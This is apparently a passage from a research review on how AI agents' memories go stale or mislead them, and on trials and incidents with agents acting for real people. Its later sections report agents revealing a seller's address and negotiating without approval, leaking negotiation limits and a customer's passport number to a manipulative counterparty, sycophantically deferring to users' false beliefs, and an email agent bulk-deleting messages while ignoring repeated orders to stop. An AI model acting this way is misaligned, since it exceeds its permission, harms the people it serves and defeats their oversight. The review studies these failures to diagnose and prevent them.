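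The method also depends on filing evidence under the right key. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of the keys in the tool test, success during the reversal fell from 95% to 78%. Real events often don't share a key with the preference they cancel. The system might file the news that the Leeds branch has closed under "shops" and the old instruction under "returns", and so never compare them. It could also discard a rule that still holds if the manager made three exceptions in a row.

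### What simulated users leave out

Nearly all the users in these experiments are simulated. In HorizonBench, a language model generated both the events in a user's life and the preferences that followed. The new preferences were mostly reasonable. For 60 questions, three people read the earlier preference and the user's side of the conversation about the event, and the majority picked the intended new preference 86.7% of the time. But real people's preferences may not change in the same way. For example, a woman who becomes a chief executive may still enjoy Socratic discussions.

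Li and colleagues also collected data from 160 real people over 13 weeks. Every two weeks, participants described a new experience they had planned and used a seven-point scale to rate six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 experiences analyzed, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points. This figure is rough, because some of the change is probably ordinary inconsistency and 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training.

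Still, it suggests that most events don't change people's preferences much, whereas 59% of HorizonBench questions are about a preference that changed. An agent trained to do well on such questions might be too quick to assume that a new job has changed what someone wants.

PersonaMem-v3 is closer to real behaviour, but its users aren't real individuals either. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the actions of about ten people with similar interests and draws each simulated user from the pool. An apparent change in one user could therefore come partly from mixing several people. Thirty days is also too short to show how tastes change over years, and losing interest in posts about cars is a much smaller change than deciding to run a shop differently.

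### What to do with an old entry

The courier strike is useful for comparing the possible remedies. The manager's usual limit for claims is thirty days. On 1 December she writes, "accept claims up to sixty days while the couriers are on strike". The strike ends before Christmas, but nobody tells the agent. In February, a customer with no good excuse claims on day 45, and the manager would refuse.

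If the agent overwrites old entries, the sixty-day limit has replaced the thirty-day one, so the agent pays. It can't go back to the old limit because it no longer has a record of it. Overwriting works well when someone plainly states a lasting change, such as a new address. On a benchmark of simple facts that get updated, Zhou and colleagues found that overwriting and retiring entries both scored 89%, compared with 58% for keeping every entry in use.

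Dating the entries preserves the old limit, but an agent that follows the newest entry still pays. *MoM* (2026) points out that existing dated memories settle conflicts by timestamp and cannot mark them as unresolved. The newest entry may be an exception, a joke or the manager's remark about another shop.

Letting entries fade with age, as people's interests often do, would weaken the older thirty-day limit before the sixty-day one unless recent rulings had reinforced it. Fading also puts rarely used instructions at risk. A rule about wedding dresses may come up only twice a year but still be valid. In the test of simple facts, favouring recent entries regardless of their subject scored 51%, worse than keeping everything in use.

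Keeping the history of a change gives the agent the most information. If an entry reads "thirty days; sixty from 1 December because of the courier strike", the agent can see why the limit was extended and that the reason may no longer hold. Similarly, *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write each memory with its evidence, the situations it covers, and whether it is active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted. A retracted preference is one the user has asked the assistant to stop using, though it may still be true. If the manager says "stop bringing up my dislike of exchanges", for example, she may still dislike them. Overwriting or deleting entries loses the distinction between superseded and retracted preferences.

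On PersonaMem-v2, the test of implied preferences, an agent using these memories was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 48.9% using the best of the other compact memories and 56.9% using the full history. Most of the gain came from training the model to pick out what mattered for the current request. When the researchers trained a version without the labels for evidence, situation and status, accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, and by 1.9 with a second agent. On VitaBench 2.0, agents using the version without labels succeeded on all four attempts more often than agents using the labeled version. A person's ability to check the history is therefore a stronger reason to keep it than measured accuracy. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their system still handles retracted preferences imperfectly.

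Asking the person is the only remedy that can reveal a change the record doesn't contain. In February, the agent could write, "The sixty-day limit was for the courier strike. Does it still apply?" But the agent first has to notice that it needs to ask. VitaBench 2.0 includes tasks that leave out a fact the agent needs. In one, a user who wants strong coffee in the morning and weak coffee in the afternoon orders a coffee for a meeting without giving the time. The Claude models averaged 27.4% on such tasks and 46.0% on tasks where the agent only had to apply the user's preferences.

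Most events change little, so the agent should ask her only about those that undermine the reason for a rule. Her answer will also go out of date eventually, and if it conflicts with a rule she made to restrain herself, someone has to decide whether her earlier or later self should prevail. For temporary rules, she can avoid much of this trouble by putting an end date in the instruction, such as "sixty days until 5 January, then check with me".

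## Experiments on memories that mislead the agent

A memory can mislead an agent even when it accurately records what the person still thinks. Suppose the agent saves the manager's remark that zips only break when customers force them. A month later, the supplier reports that a batch of coats left the factory with faulty zips. If the agent keeps refusing claims for those coats because of her remark, it is agreeing with her about a fact she got wrong. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user when the task calls for independent judgment.

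The agent's own actions can also mislead it. If it wrongly refuses a coat with a broken zip and saves the refusal, it may look up that case when another coat with a broken zip arrives and refuse that one too.

### Two weeks of real conversations

The best evidence from real users comes from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026). For two weeks, 38 US students put their usual chatbot questions, about 90 each, to a chatbot the researchers had set up. Five models then answered new questions with and without this history.

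The researchers measured two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy means being overly agreeable or flattering. To test for it, they adapted ten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of them cases where the forum had decided that the poster did. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest any wrongdoing at all. Some models saw a large increase when they had a memory profile, which is a summary of the user that a model wrote from the conversations:

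| Model | Sycophantic answers with no history | Change with the full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

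The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may explain part of its effect. Sheer length seems to matter as well. Unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the user raised the rate by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama. (Llama's figures are less reliable, because it responded to many of the long histories with gibberish, and the researchers left those out.)

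Perspective sycophancy means mirroring the user's point of view. The students rated how closely two models' explanations of political topics matched their own views. Giving the models the conversations made no significant difference by itself. But students rated a model's explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their views, on a four-point scale, when it could infer their politics very accurately than when it couldn't infer them at all.

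Agreement sycophancy, by contrast, didn't depend on how well the model understood the student's personality. An agent that knows little about the manager might therefore still tell her that she treated a customer fairly, even if she didn't. She may get a more reliable answer from a model without her profile.

### What a list of memories leaves out

It may seem odd that a short profile had more effect than the conversations behind it. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, investigated a likely reason. They built a benchmark called MIST from simulated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief. A model then answered a question that the belief bore on. It had either the old chat or a few memories that a commercial system had extracted from it. Among questions that the model got right with no history, they counted how often it switched to the user's wrong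 answer. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

| What the model had | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The old chat | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The old chat contains both the mistake and the assistant's reply, but Mem0 mostly extracts what the user said. It would keep the manager's remark about zips and drop the assistant's answer that zips can be faulty. When Bensal and colleagues had the assistant criticize the user's belief instead of supporting it, the rate on moral questions barely changed with Mem0, from 43.7% to 42.1%. With Zep, which keeps more of the assistant's side, it fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user accepted the criticism, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%, since the user's words then included the correction.

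The wording around the memories accounts for only part of the effect. Even with the same minimal prompt, models gave the user's wrong answer to 27.7% of moral questions when they had extracted memories and 12.6% when they had the chat.

Bensal and colleagues tried three remedies on Mem0, starting from a rate of 41.0% on moral questions. Warning the model that memories may contain misconceptions lowered the rate to 26.5%. Having Mem0 extract memories from the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages lowered it to 20.3%, but the system then often recorded the assistant's corrections as the user's own views. Replacing the memories with a prose summary of both sides of the conversation worked best, lowering the rate to 12.8% and slightly improving scores on a separate recall test.

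This summary had no way to reconcile new information with old. Even with a summary, the manager's prohibitions would need their own list, as they do after compaction.

### Memories in the wrong place

A memory can also be correct and complete but irrelevant to the question. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 cases, with a list of about ten memories per user. In 200 cases, memories from one part of the user's life could affect an unrelated answer. Another 200 tested whether the model would defer to the user's beliefs on a question that called for an objective answer. The remaining 100 required the model to use a memory.

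The median model failed 53% of the first group, 97% of the second and 16.5% of the third. The first two figures are much higher than we should expect in everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases that made models fail and, in those two groups, counted a case as a failure if any of three answers was bad. The results are more useful for comparing models. Gemini 3 Pro failed only 4% of the cases that required a memory but all of the sycophancy cases, so a model that uses memories well may still fail to ignore them when it should.

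One common error was applying the user's characteristics to someone else. A refund agent might similarly assume that a customer treats her coat the way the manager treats her own.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) breaks the problem into five tasks. In three of them, memory shouldn't decide the answer, because the question is factual, the memory applies to a different situation, or better evidence contradicts the memory. The other two test whether the model uses a valid preference and whether it picks the current version of one that has changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of the factual questions correctly with no memory, but only 56% to 63% with any of seven memory systems.

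Better search probably wouldn't solve this. When a smaller model was tested with three of the systems, 61% to 62% of its errors happened after the system had found the relevant memory, which the model then used badly.

Both groups found that blunt remedies also suppress useful memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues let through only memories that closely resembled the question, failures on the sycophancy cases fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a needed memory rose from 20% to 97%. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. This raised accuracy by 31.6 points when evidence contradicted a memory and the model had the full dialogue, but lowered it by 13 to 21 points on tasks that called for personalization. Asking "Are you sure?" made results worse on average in all four set-ups they tried.

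The prompt with the best balance in PersistBench told the model to sort memories by relevance and never to treat the user's opinions as facts. A model can follow the second instruction more easily if each memory is labeled as a fact or an opinion.

### From a remark to a rule

In these benchmarks, either the researchers or a separate memory system supplied the memories, but many personal agents write their own. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in two such agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, on 1,600 tasks. In each task, a user made a questionable claim during a five-turn chat. The researchers then wiped the conversation but kept the agent's notes, and asked three neutral questions in a new chat.

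When the agent had saved the claim, its later answers relied on it 68.1% of the time, compared with 35.6% when it hadn't. The second figure is above zero because a model can arrive at the same view by itself. The gap was still 28.4 points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, so differences between tasks explain little of it.

Newer models did much better overall, but they still did worse with a saved claim. For the latest generation in four model families, including GPT-6 Sol, the rates were 40.8% with a saved claim and 16.8% without. For their predecessors, they were 75.9% and 47.3%.

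The agent often overstated in its notes what the user had said. In 38.8% of runs, it recorded the claim as a stable preference, a fact or a reusable procedure when the user hadn't given it that status, and in 25.0% it left out who had said it. For example, it might record "The manager thinks customers force their zips" as "zips break when customers force them". The agent sided with the claim in later answers most often when its notes had overstated the claim's status.

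The user's phrasing also affected what the agent saved. Hermes-Agent saved 23% of claims when the user presented them as personal opinions, but 74% of the same claims when the user presented them as notes to remember.

Mao and colleagues tested several remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. With Hermes-Agent, these were the effects on questions in the same domain as the claim:

| What happened between the two chats | Later answers that relied on the claim |
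|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.3% |
| The user took the claim back in conversation | 33.6% |
| The user asked the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% |
| The agent was to treat all notes as unverified | 27.8% |

Taking the claim back did little here, although it worked very well in MIST. This is probably because the user in MIST took the claim back before the memory system extracted anything, while here the note already existed. If the manager discovers that she was wrong about zips, she should ask the agent to change the note, then check that it did. Even after two requests to edit, about three quarters of the saved claims were still somewhere in the notes, though perhaps with a correction beside them.

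Treating every note as unverified had the largest effect, but it would presumably also make the agent less likely to follow instructions that it should follow. The study didn't measure that side effect.

Preventing bad notes worked about as well as correcting them. When Hermes-Agent was strongly instructed not to save the claim, it did so in 14.2% of runs, down from 22.8%, and later reliance on the claim across all tasks fell from 35.3% to 29.3%. Fewer notes can't account for all of that 6-point drop. If saving a claim raises the failure rate by 32.5 points, saving it in 8.6 fewer runs out of every 100 should lower the overall rate by less than 3 points. The remaining notes overstated the claim less often, which may explain some of the rest.

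### Agents that copy themselves

The second mechanism, which does not require flattery, is what Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) call experience-following. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, they studied three agents that saved their past work and looked up similar cases as examples. One answered questions about health records, one planned driving routes for a few seconds ahead, and one identified attacks on computer networks. They found that the more closely a new case resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output.

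Reusing a stored output helps if the output was right. If it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error and save the result as another bad example. The error then spreads to separate tasks that merely look alike, whereas in the compounding bound for imitation, one mistake spoils later steps of the same task.

How much damage this does depends on what the agent saves:

| What the agent added to its starting examples | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
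|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything it did | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that matched the right answer closely enough | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The agents performed worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing, and the difference was clear for two of them. To check that errors in the memory were responsible, Xiong and colleagues replaced the driving agent's stored outputs with correct ones. Its performance improved at once. When the agent saved everything, the gap between the original and corrected versions widened over time.

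Deleting records that had repeatedly led to poor results also helped, but only when the results were judged reliably. For network attacks, deletion raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when results were checked against the correct answers, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged them.

Most refund claims have no reference answer to check against, so the manager would have to judge the agent's rulings herself. The agent could save a ruling as an example only after she has reviewed it. Labeling rulings as the agent's own isn't enough, because a model may still imitate a labeled example. These experiments mostly used GPT-4o-mini, and stronger models may copy less blindly. However, Xiong and colleagues saw the same tendency in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

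### Rules that come back after deletion

Agents also save general lessons from their work. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) argue that an agent can relearn a faulty lesson after it is deleted, because the decisions based on that lesson are still in the record. They call this error reproduction. Suppose the refund agent concludes from a few cases that coats with broken zips have usually been misused. It refuses refunds on fifty such coats, and the manager then deletes the rule. The next time the agent looks for patterns, it finds the fifty refusals, concludes that the shop nearly always refuses refunds for broken zips, and writes the rule again.

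Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps the records but not the lessons:

1. After each task, the agent saves what it did and whether it succeeded.
2. For a new task, it considers four ways to use past records: read them directly, extract patterns of action from successes, draw up a plan from successes, or derive warnings from failures. It picks whichever has worked best on similar tasks, with a bonus for methods it has rarely tried.
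3. It retrieves up to five suitable records, sometimes with one success added for contrast, and if necessary writes guidance for this task alone.
4. It does the task, saves the new record and discards the guidance.

Wang and colleagues tested this with three models on simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task, agents using Anti-Persistence succeeded 59.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for agents that kept only raw records, 49.0% for those that kept only lessons, and 49.3% for those that kept both. Anti-Persistence also needed the fewest calls to the language model on average, partly because it often used old records without writing any guidance.

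A narrower test changed only whether the agent kept its guidance after using it. Discarding the guidance was better in all four combinations tested, but the gain ranged from 3.3 to 28.0 points.

These results are good evidence for discarding lessons, but much weaker evidence that discarding helps because it prevents error reproduction. Wang and colleagues labeled a lesson as suspect if agents did worse on the tasks where they retrieved it. In most of the six settings, lessons derived from work done under a suspect lesson were more often suspect themselves. But agents may have retrieved some lessons on harder tasks, and the data don't include the number of lessons in each group. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Anti-Persistence can also reproduce errors, because bad guidance affects the records the agent keeps. In the zip example, the fifty refusals would still be in the records. The agent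 would need the manager's corrections, or some other sign that the refusals were mistakes, to avoid deriving the same guidance from them.

Stored lessons can also help when they are correct. On 30 tasks involving everyday apps, an agent succeeded 23% of the time with no lessons, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. The refund agent should therefore keep rules that the manager wrote or approved, but work out its own again rather than storing them.

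### Agreeing with her and acting for her

All the sycophancy benchmarks penalize a model for following the user's beliefs, but an agent acting on the user's behalf sometimes has to follow those beliefs to do its job.

It helps to ask whether the right answer would change if someone else were in charge of refunds. Whether this batch of zips is faulty doesn't depend on who is in charge, so the manager's opinion shouldn't outweigh the supplier's report. But whoever runs customer service decides how long the shop should go on paying for faulty zips. If the manager has chosen two years, an agent that refuses after one because most shops do is substituting its judgment for hers.

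Many decisions combine the two. Suppose she tells the agent to refuse all claims for broken zips because customers force them. The decision is hers, but her reason is wrong for this batch. Continuing to refuse the claims would be sycophantic, and paying them without telling her would exceed the agent's permission. The agent should hold the claims and show her the supplier's report. If she reads it and still wants to refuse, the agent can no longer object that she is misinformed, although the law or the shop's own rules might still require payment.

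If the shop instead wants to predict how she would rule on these coats today, the agent should take her mistaken belief into account, because she would rely on it.

Some of the benchmark failures may therefore be agents doing what the user wanted. In one of Mao and colleagues' tasks, a user says that people should catalogue everything and never throw anything away, a method she calls Sentimental Archiving. The agent later has to draft a guide for new clients on tackling a cluttered room, and fails if it recommends this method. But according to the task's background notes, the user runs a consulting business with the tagline "Preserve Your Past, Organize Your Present". She might well want a guide to the method she sells. An agent acting for her could write that guide and tell her separately that professionals advise against the method. It should answer differently if a client asks whether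 the method works.

The moral questions in MIST raise a similar doubt. Memory affected the models' answers to these far more than their answers to the scientific questions, perhaps in part because the models treated the user's stated norm as the standard to apply. Bensal and colleagues chose dilemmas on which most people agree, so adopting the user's norm usually led to a poor answer. But an agent deciding how generous to be with a customer's late claim should apply the manager's standard, even if most people would choose another.

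### What the agent may write to memory

Whether the agent can make these distinctions later depends on what its notes preserve. The experiments suggest that a note should record who said something, whether it was an opinion, an instruction or a decision, what it was meant to cover, and what anyone said against it. For the refund agent, this might look as follows:

| What happened | A misleading note | A better note |
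|---|---|---|
| The manager remarked that customers force their zips, and the agent replied that some zips are faulty | "Zips break when customers force them" | "Manager's opinion: customers force their zips. Agent mentioned factory faults. She did not respond." |
| She told the agent to refuse late claims on sale items | "Manager is strict about late claims" | "Manager's instruction: refuse late claims on sale items. She said nothing about other items." |
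| The agent refused a coat with a broken zip, and nobody checked the ruling | "Refuse coats with broken zips" | "Agent's ruling: refused this coat. Not reviewed, so do not use as an example." |

Nobody has tested these rules together. The evidence that overstated notes cause more errors than accurate ones is also partly correlational, since Mao and colleagues didn't compare overstated and accurate versions of the same notes. But the better notes are only a few words longer, and they would let the manager see what the agent has concluded about her.

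The notes should also link each ruling to the notes the agent relied on. When the manager corrects her remark about zips, the agent can then find the refusals based on it, mark them as mistakes, and ask her whether to reopen the claims.

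## Trials and incidents with agents acting for real people

In most of the experiments so far, a wrong answer had no consequences for anyone. In a few trials, however, agents bought and sold people's belongings, and in some incidents an agent deleted someone's email or gave out their address. These cases involve real wishes and sometimes real losses, although the agents usually knew very little about the people they were acting for.

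### A market run by agents

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude trade for them in a week-long office market. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each person's answers became their agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals, and nobody could approve a deal or step in. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods.

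The participants were broadly satisfied. They rated the fairness of deals at about 4 on average, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). 46% said they would pay for a similar service.

One man's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. The agent had predicted his taste very well, but he probably didn't need a second one. A list of his past purchases might have prevented the mistake if the agent had treated the first snowboard as a reason not to buy another, but it could also have treated it as further evidence that he likes that model.

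Anthropic also ran a hidden experiment. It ran the same market four times, and only one run led to real exchanges. In two runs, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The choice of model affected the deals but hardly affected what people thought of them:

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
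|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness rating, where 4 is even | 4.05 against 4.06 |
| Satisfaction with deals, out of 7 | 0.2 higher, which could easily be chance |

The average item cost about $20, so these price differences are not trivial. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

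Participants ranked their results from all four runs before learning which run was real. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. If everyone had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. Some of the 11 may have had good reasons, such as liking what Haiku bought. The sums were also small, since 186 deals among 69 people meant about five deals each, and a difference of $2.50 per deal comes to roughly $13 per person.

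### Why satisfied people are weak evidence

A person can't judge how well an agent served her without knowing what a better agent would have done. Someone who gets $38 for a broken bike may be delighted, and in ordinary use nobody would tell her that she could have got $65. The participants in Project Deal also volunteered, worked for the company that made the agents, and received the $100 from the experimenters, so they were probably easier to please than most customers.

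People may prefer help that earns them less. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. In one game, an AI advisor suggested moves. In another, a coach commented on the move a player was planning. In the third, players could hand a turn to a delegate, whose moves they couldn't overrule. People preferred the advisor but gained most on average in the game with the delegate. About half of the delegate's advantage went to players who weren't using it, because other people's delegates made them better offers, so a player's good result doesn't prove that her own agent served her well.

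The experimenters assigned each player's chips a value, so a delegate didn't have to work out what anyone wanted. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested more directly whether an agent could do that. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books themselves. The agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45, while guessing would get 22 or 23 right on average.

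Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it is still a modest gain over guessing, and some of that gain might come from knowing which books most people like. The agents traded well. The market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their participants, and a satisfaction survey alone wouldn't have revealed this problem.

### The skill of giving instructions

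Some participants in Project Deal told their agents to bargain hard, including one who wanted his to "lowball at first" when buying. Another asked his agent to be nice because the other traders were colleagues. The aggressive instructions had no detectable effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because their asking prices were about $26 higher on average.

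The agents followed their instructions at least in part. One employee asked his agent to negotiate in the style of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout. But someone who tells an agent to "bargain hard" wants a better price, and the agent can sound tough without getting one.

Instructions mattered much more in *Agentic Interactions* (2026). Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota, once as the buyer and once as the seller. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, so a deal between those prices divided $4,000 between them. Participants earned a bonus based on how much of this their agents won. They could test their instructions in simulated negotiations as often as they liked before submitting them.

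Everyone therefore had the same goal, so differences in taste couldn't explain differences in the results. Yet the results varied at least as much as when people negotiated directly, and they depended on who had written the instructions. The writers' characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about them. A numerical representation of the instructions' meaning explained 63%. Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's goal.

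Machine fluency may reflect effort as well as skill. The bonus was small, only $2 for an agent that split the $4,000 evenly in both roles, so some people may have tried harder than others. Still, the experiment made the task unusually easy, because the goal was a single number and people could test their instructions before relying on them. The refund manager has to describe when a late claim deserves an exception, and she can't test her instructions on imaginary customers unless the shop builds a simulator.

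Imas and colleagues compare such instructions to a contract that can't cover every situation. The model handles the rest in its own way, and the person can't easily see how. A record of past decisions could guide it in some of those situations, which might help people who decide well but write poor instructions. In the lottery experiment described earlier, people's past choices predicted their later ones slightly better than their instructions did. But nobody seems to have tested whether adding such a record would narrow the gap between people who write good instructions and people who write poor ones.

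Anthropic acknowledges some tension between its result and this one. The results probably differ partly because Anthropic compared only aggressive and non-aggressive instructions, while the car buyers and sellers wrote whole strategies. The asking prices also suggest that instructions in Project Deal could matter when they contained a number. The models may also explain some of the difference. Anthropic compared its smallest model with its best, whereas Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference.

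### When the principal changes her limit

Nobody in Project Deal could change their mind once the bargaining began. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) used simulated principals, whose limits are known exactly, to test what happens when people can. The benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has 1,764 scenarios in which an agent negotiates for someone over matters such as refunds, hospital bills and second-hand sales.

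Suppose a customer sends an agent to get a refund from a clothes shop for a $200 coat. The agent may accept $180 or more on its own, must ask her about any offer of at least $140 but less than $180, and must never accept less than $140. In 30% of the situations, the principal tightens the lower limit after the negotiation has started. If the customer raises hers to $160 and the agent then settles for $150, it has followed her old limit.

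Liu counts an episode as a faithful success only if the agent reaches the right outcome, stays within its limits, asks when it has to, and keeps the principal's secrets. Success rates for the 17 open-weight models tested ranged from 6% to 75% of episodes. A simple program that followed careful rules succeeded in 92%, so most scenarios were solvable.

The models reached 13,755 agreements, and 48% involved at least one breach. Of the agreements made after a principal had tightened her limit, 13% met the old limit but not the new one. In 29% of the agreements with a breach, the price was still better than the principal's limit. A principal who saw only the final price would probably be satisfied then, even though her agent had revealed her medical history or skipped a question it was supposed to ask.

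Models also revealed limits they were supposed to keep secret. One told an internet company that its client would take legal steps unless they reached a deal "at or above $145", and the company settled at exactly $145. When Liu added to the careful program's messages one sentence that revealed the limit, the program's average share of the possible gain fell from 70% to zero. The other side can also get information by asking for it. In one episode, the other side claimed that an automated compliance check needed the customer's passport number and home address, and the agent supplied both.

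These rates probably overstate how badly current agents would do in practice. Liu didn't test the leading commercial models, ran most of the tested models with reasoning turned off, and scripted an opponent that exploits mistakes more aggressively than today's models do. But the benchmark can detect breaches that Project Deal couldn't. Liu also compared safeguards, though on only one model. Adding a checklist of duties to the instructions had no clear effect. A code check on binding actions removed nearly all the unauthorized agreements but didn't stop the agent from giving away secrets in its messages.

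### The keyboard sale

In September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's Muse agent manage his Facebook Marketplace listings. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* describes his screenshots of what followed. A buyer arranged to collect a keyboard listed for CA$15 and reached Robb's building at about 9:15 pm, but nobody came down. At 9:27 the buyer received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb wasn't available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a bad rating.

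According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), citing the Guardian, the seller, Robb, had entered his address as the pickup location but says he never allowed Muse to give it to buyers. He also says Muse negotiated without his approval. The buyer believed throughout that he was talking to Robb, and later received an apology claiming that Robb had "got tied up".

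The screenshots show the messages, but not what permissions Robb had accepted when he set up the agent or why it acted as it did. The address illustrates the difference between a prediction and a permission. Anyone who enters a pickup location presumably expects a buyer to see it eventually, but sellers normally choose the buyer and the time first, and Robb didn't get to choose either. Afterwards he told the agent, "Don't agree for pickup unless you check with me," in an exchange quoted in TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*.

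The agent also sent its messages under Robb's name. If another agent later learned from his Marketplace conversations, the first agent's "Yep I'm here!" would appear to be Robb's own words.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue asked her OpenClaw agent to check her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshots, which show the agent running commands to delete email in bulk. One command had a note about trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on the agent's list of things to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing, at 6:01 she told it not to do that, and at 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop, the second time in capitals. The agent carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

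She says compaction dropped her instruction when it shortened the conversation. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real one was large enough to trigger compaction. Her explanation is plausible, since some agents in the email experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues also began deleting messages after compaction dropped a similar instruction.

But the screenshots can't confirm her diagnosis, because they show what the agent did but not the summary it was working from. To check it, someone would need to compare the text the model received before and after compaction. If the instruction was still there after compaction, the model ignored it, and the problem needs a different fix.

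The loss of the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop, since she sent those messages later. Perhaps the software didn't deliver them until the agent finished its current run, or perhaps the model received them and continued anyway. Either way, a principal who plans to supervise her agent from a phone needs a stop button that doesn't depend on the model to work.

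The agent's performance on the test inbox had given her reason to trust it, but only on short tasks. A refund agent might likewise wait for approval every day in October, then act without it in the first week of January, when the queue is ten times as long.

Newer products make such rules part of their design. *Anthropic's new AI agent Claude Duet can work while users are away* (Quasim, 2026) reports that the agent asks for approval before sending messages, making payments, signing documents or deleting information. It won't transfer money between a user's accounts even with approval. Yue's instruction was a similar rule, so the important difference is whether ordinary software enforces the rule or the model has to retain it.

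### Constraints that stop influencing the agent

An agent can also fail to act on a rule or other information that is still in its context window. Researchers at Meta call this behavioral state decay. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that note a requirement early in a task and then violate it while fixing something unrelated, or that retry a command they have already seen fail.

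Their remedy adds a second model that watches the first. In the main experiments, it worked as follows:

1. After each step, the second model reads the task description, the last eight messages and its own notes.
2. It updates the notes, which list stable facts and requirements, what the agent has tried, and a private summary of progress.
3. It then either sends the agent a short reminder or stays silent. It should send one only if the reminder is likely to change the agent's next decision.
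4. The reminder appears for one decision and doesn't stay in the agent's context.

In one airline task, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the booking system listed him as a regular member. The agent paid him compensation based on his claim when it had no reminders, but relied on the record when it had them. A refund agent could use the same kind of reminder when a customer says the manager has already promised him a refund.

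Wu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the second model and measured how many tasks the agents completed:

| Tasks | Acting model | Without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in a computer terminal | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Working in a computer terminal | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| Customer service | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| Customer service | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

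The stronger model's gains are small. It completed 45.9% of the 85 terminal tasks, up from 43.5%, a difference of two tasks that could be luck.

It is also unclear how much of the gain for Sonnet, the weaker model, came from memory. A more capable model was monitoring it, which might help regardless of what that model remembered. In a separate comparison on the customer service tasks, Sonnet completed 61.2% with the full system and 60.8% when the second model kept no notes. The gap is larger if the three kinds of customer service count equally (64.3% against 61.0%), but most of that difference comes from 50 airline tasks. Reminding the agent at every step worked about as well as reminding it selectively.

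A poor supervisor can make an agent perform worse. When a smaller open-weight model with no special training wrote the reminders, the agent did slightly worse than with no reminders. After the model was trained, its reminders helped slightly. Even Opus sometimes presented a guess too confidently or raised needless concerns.

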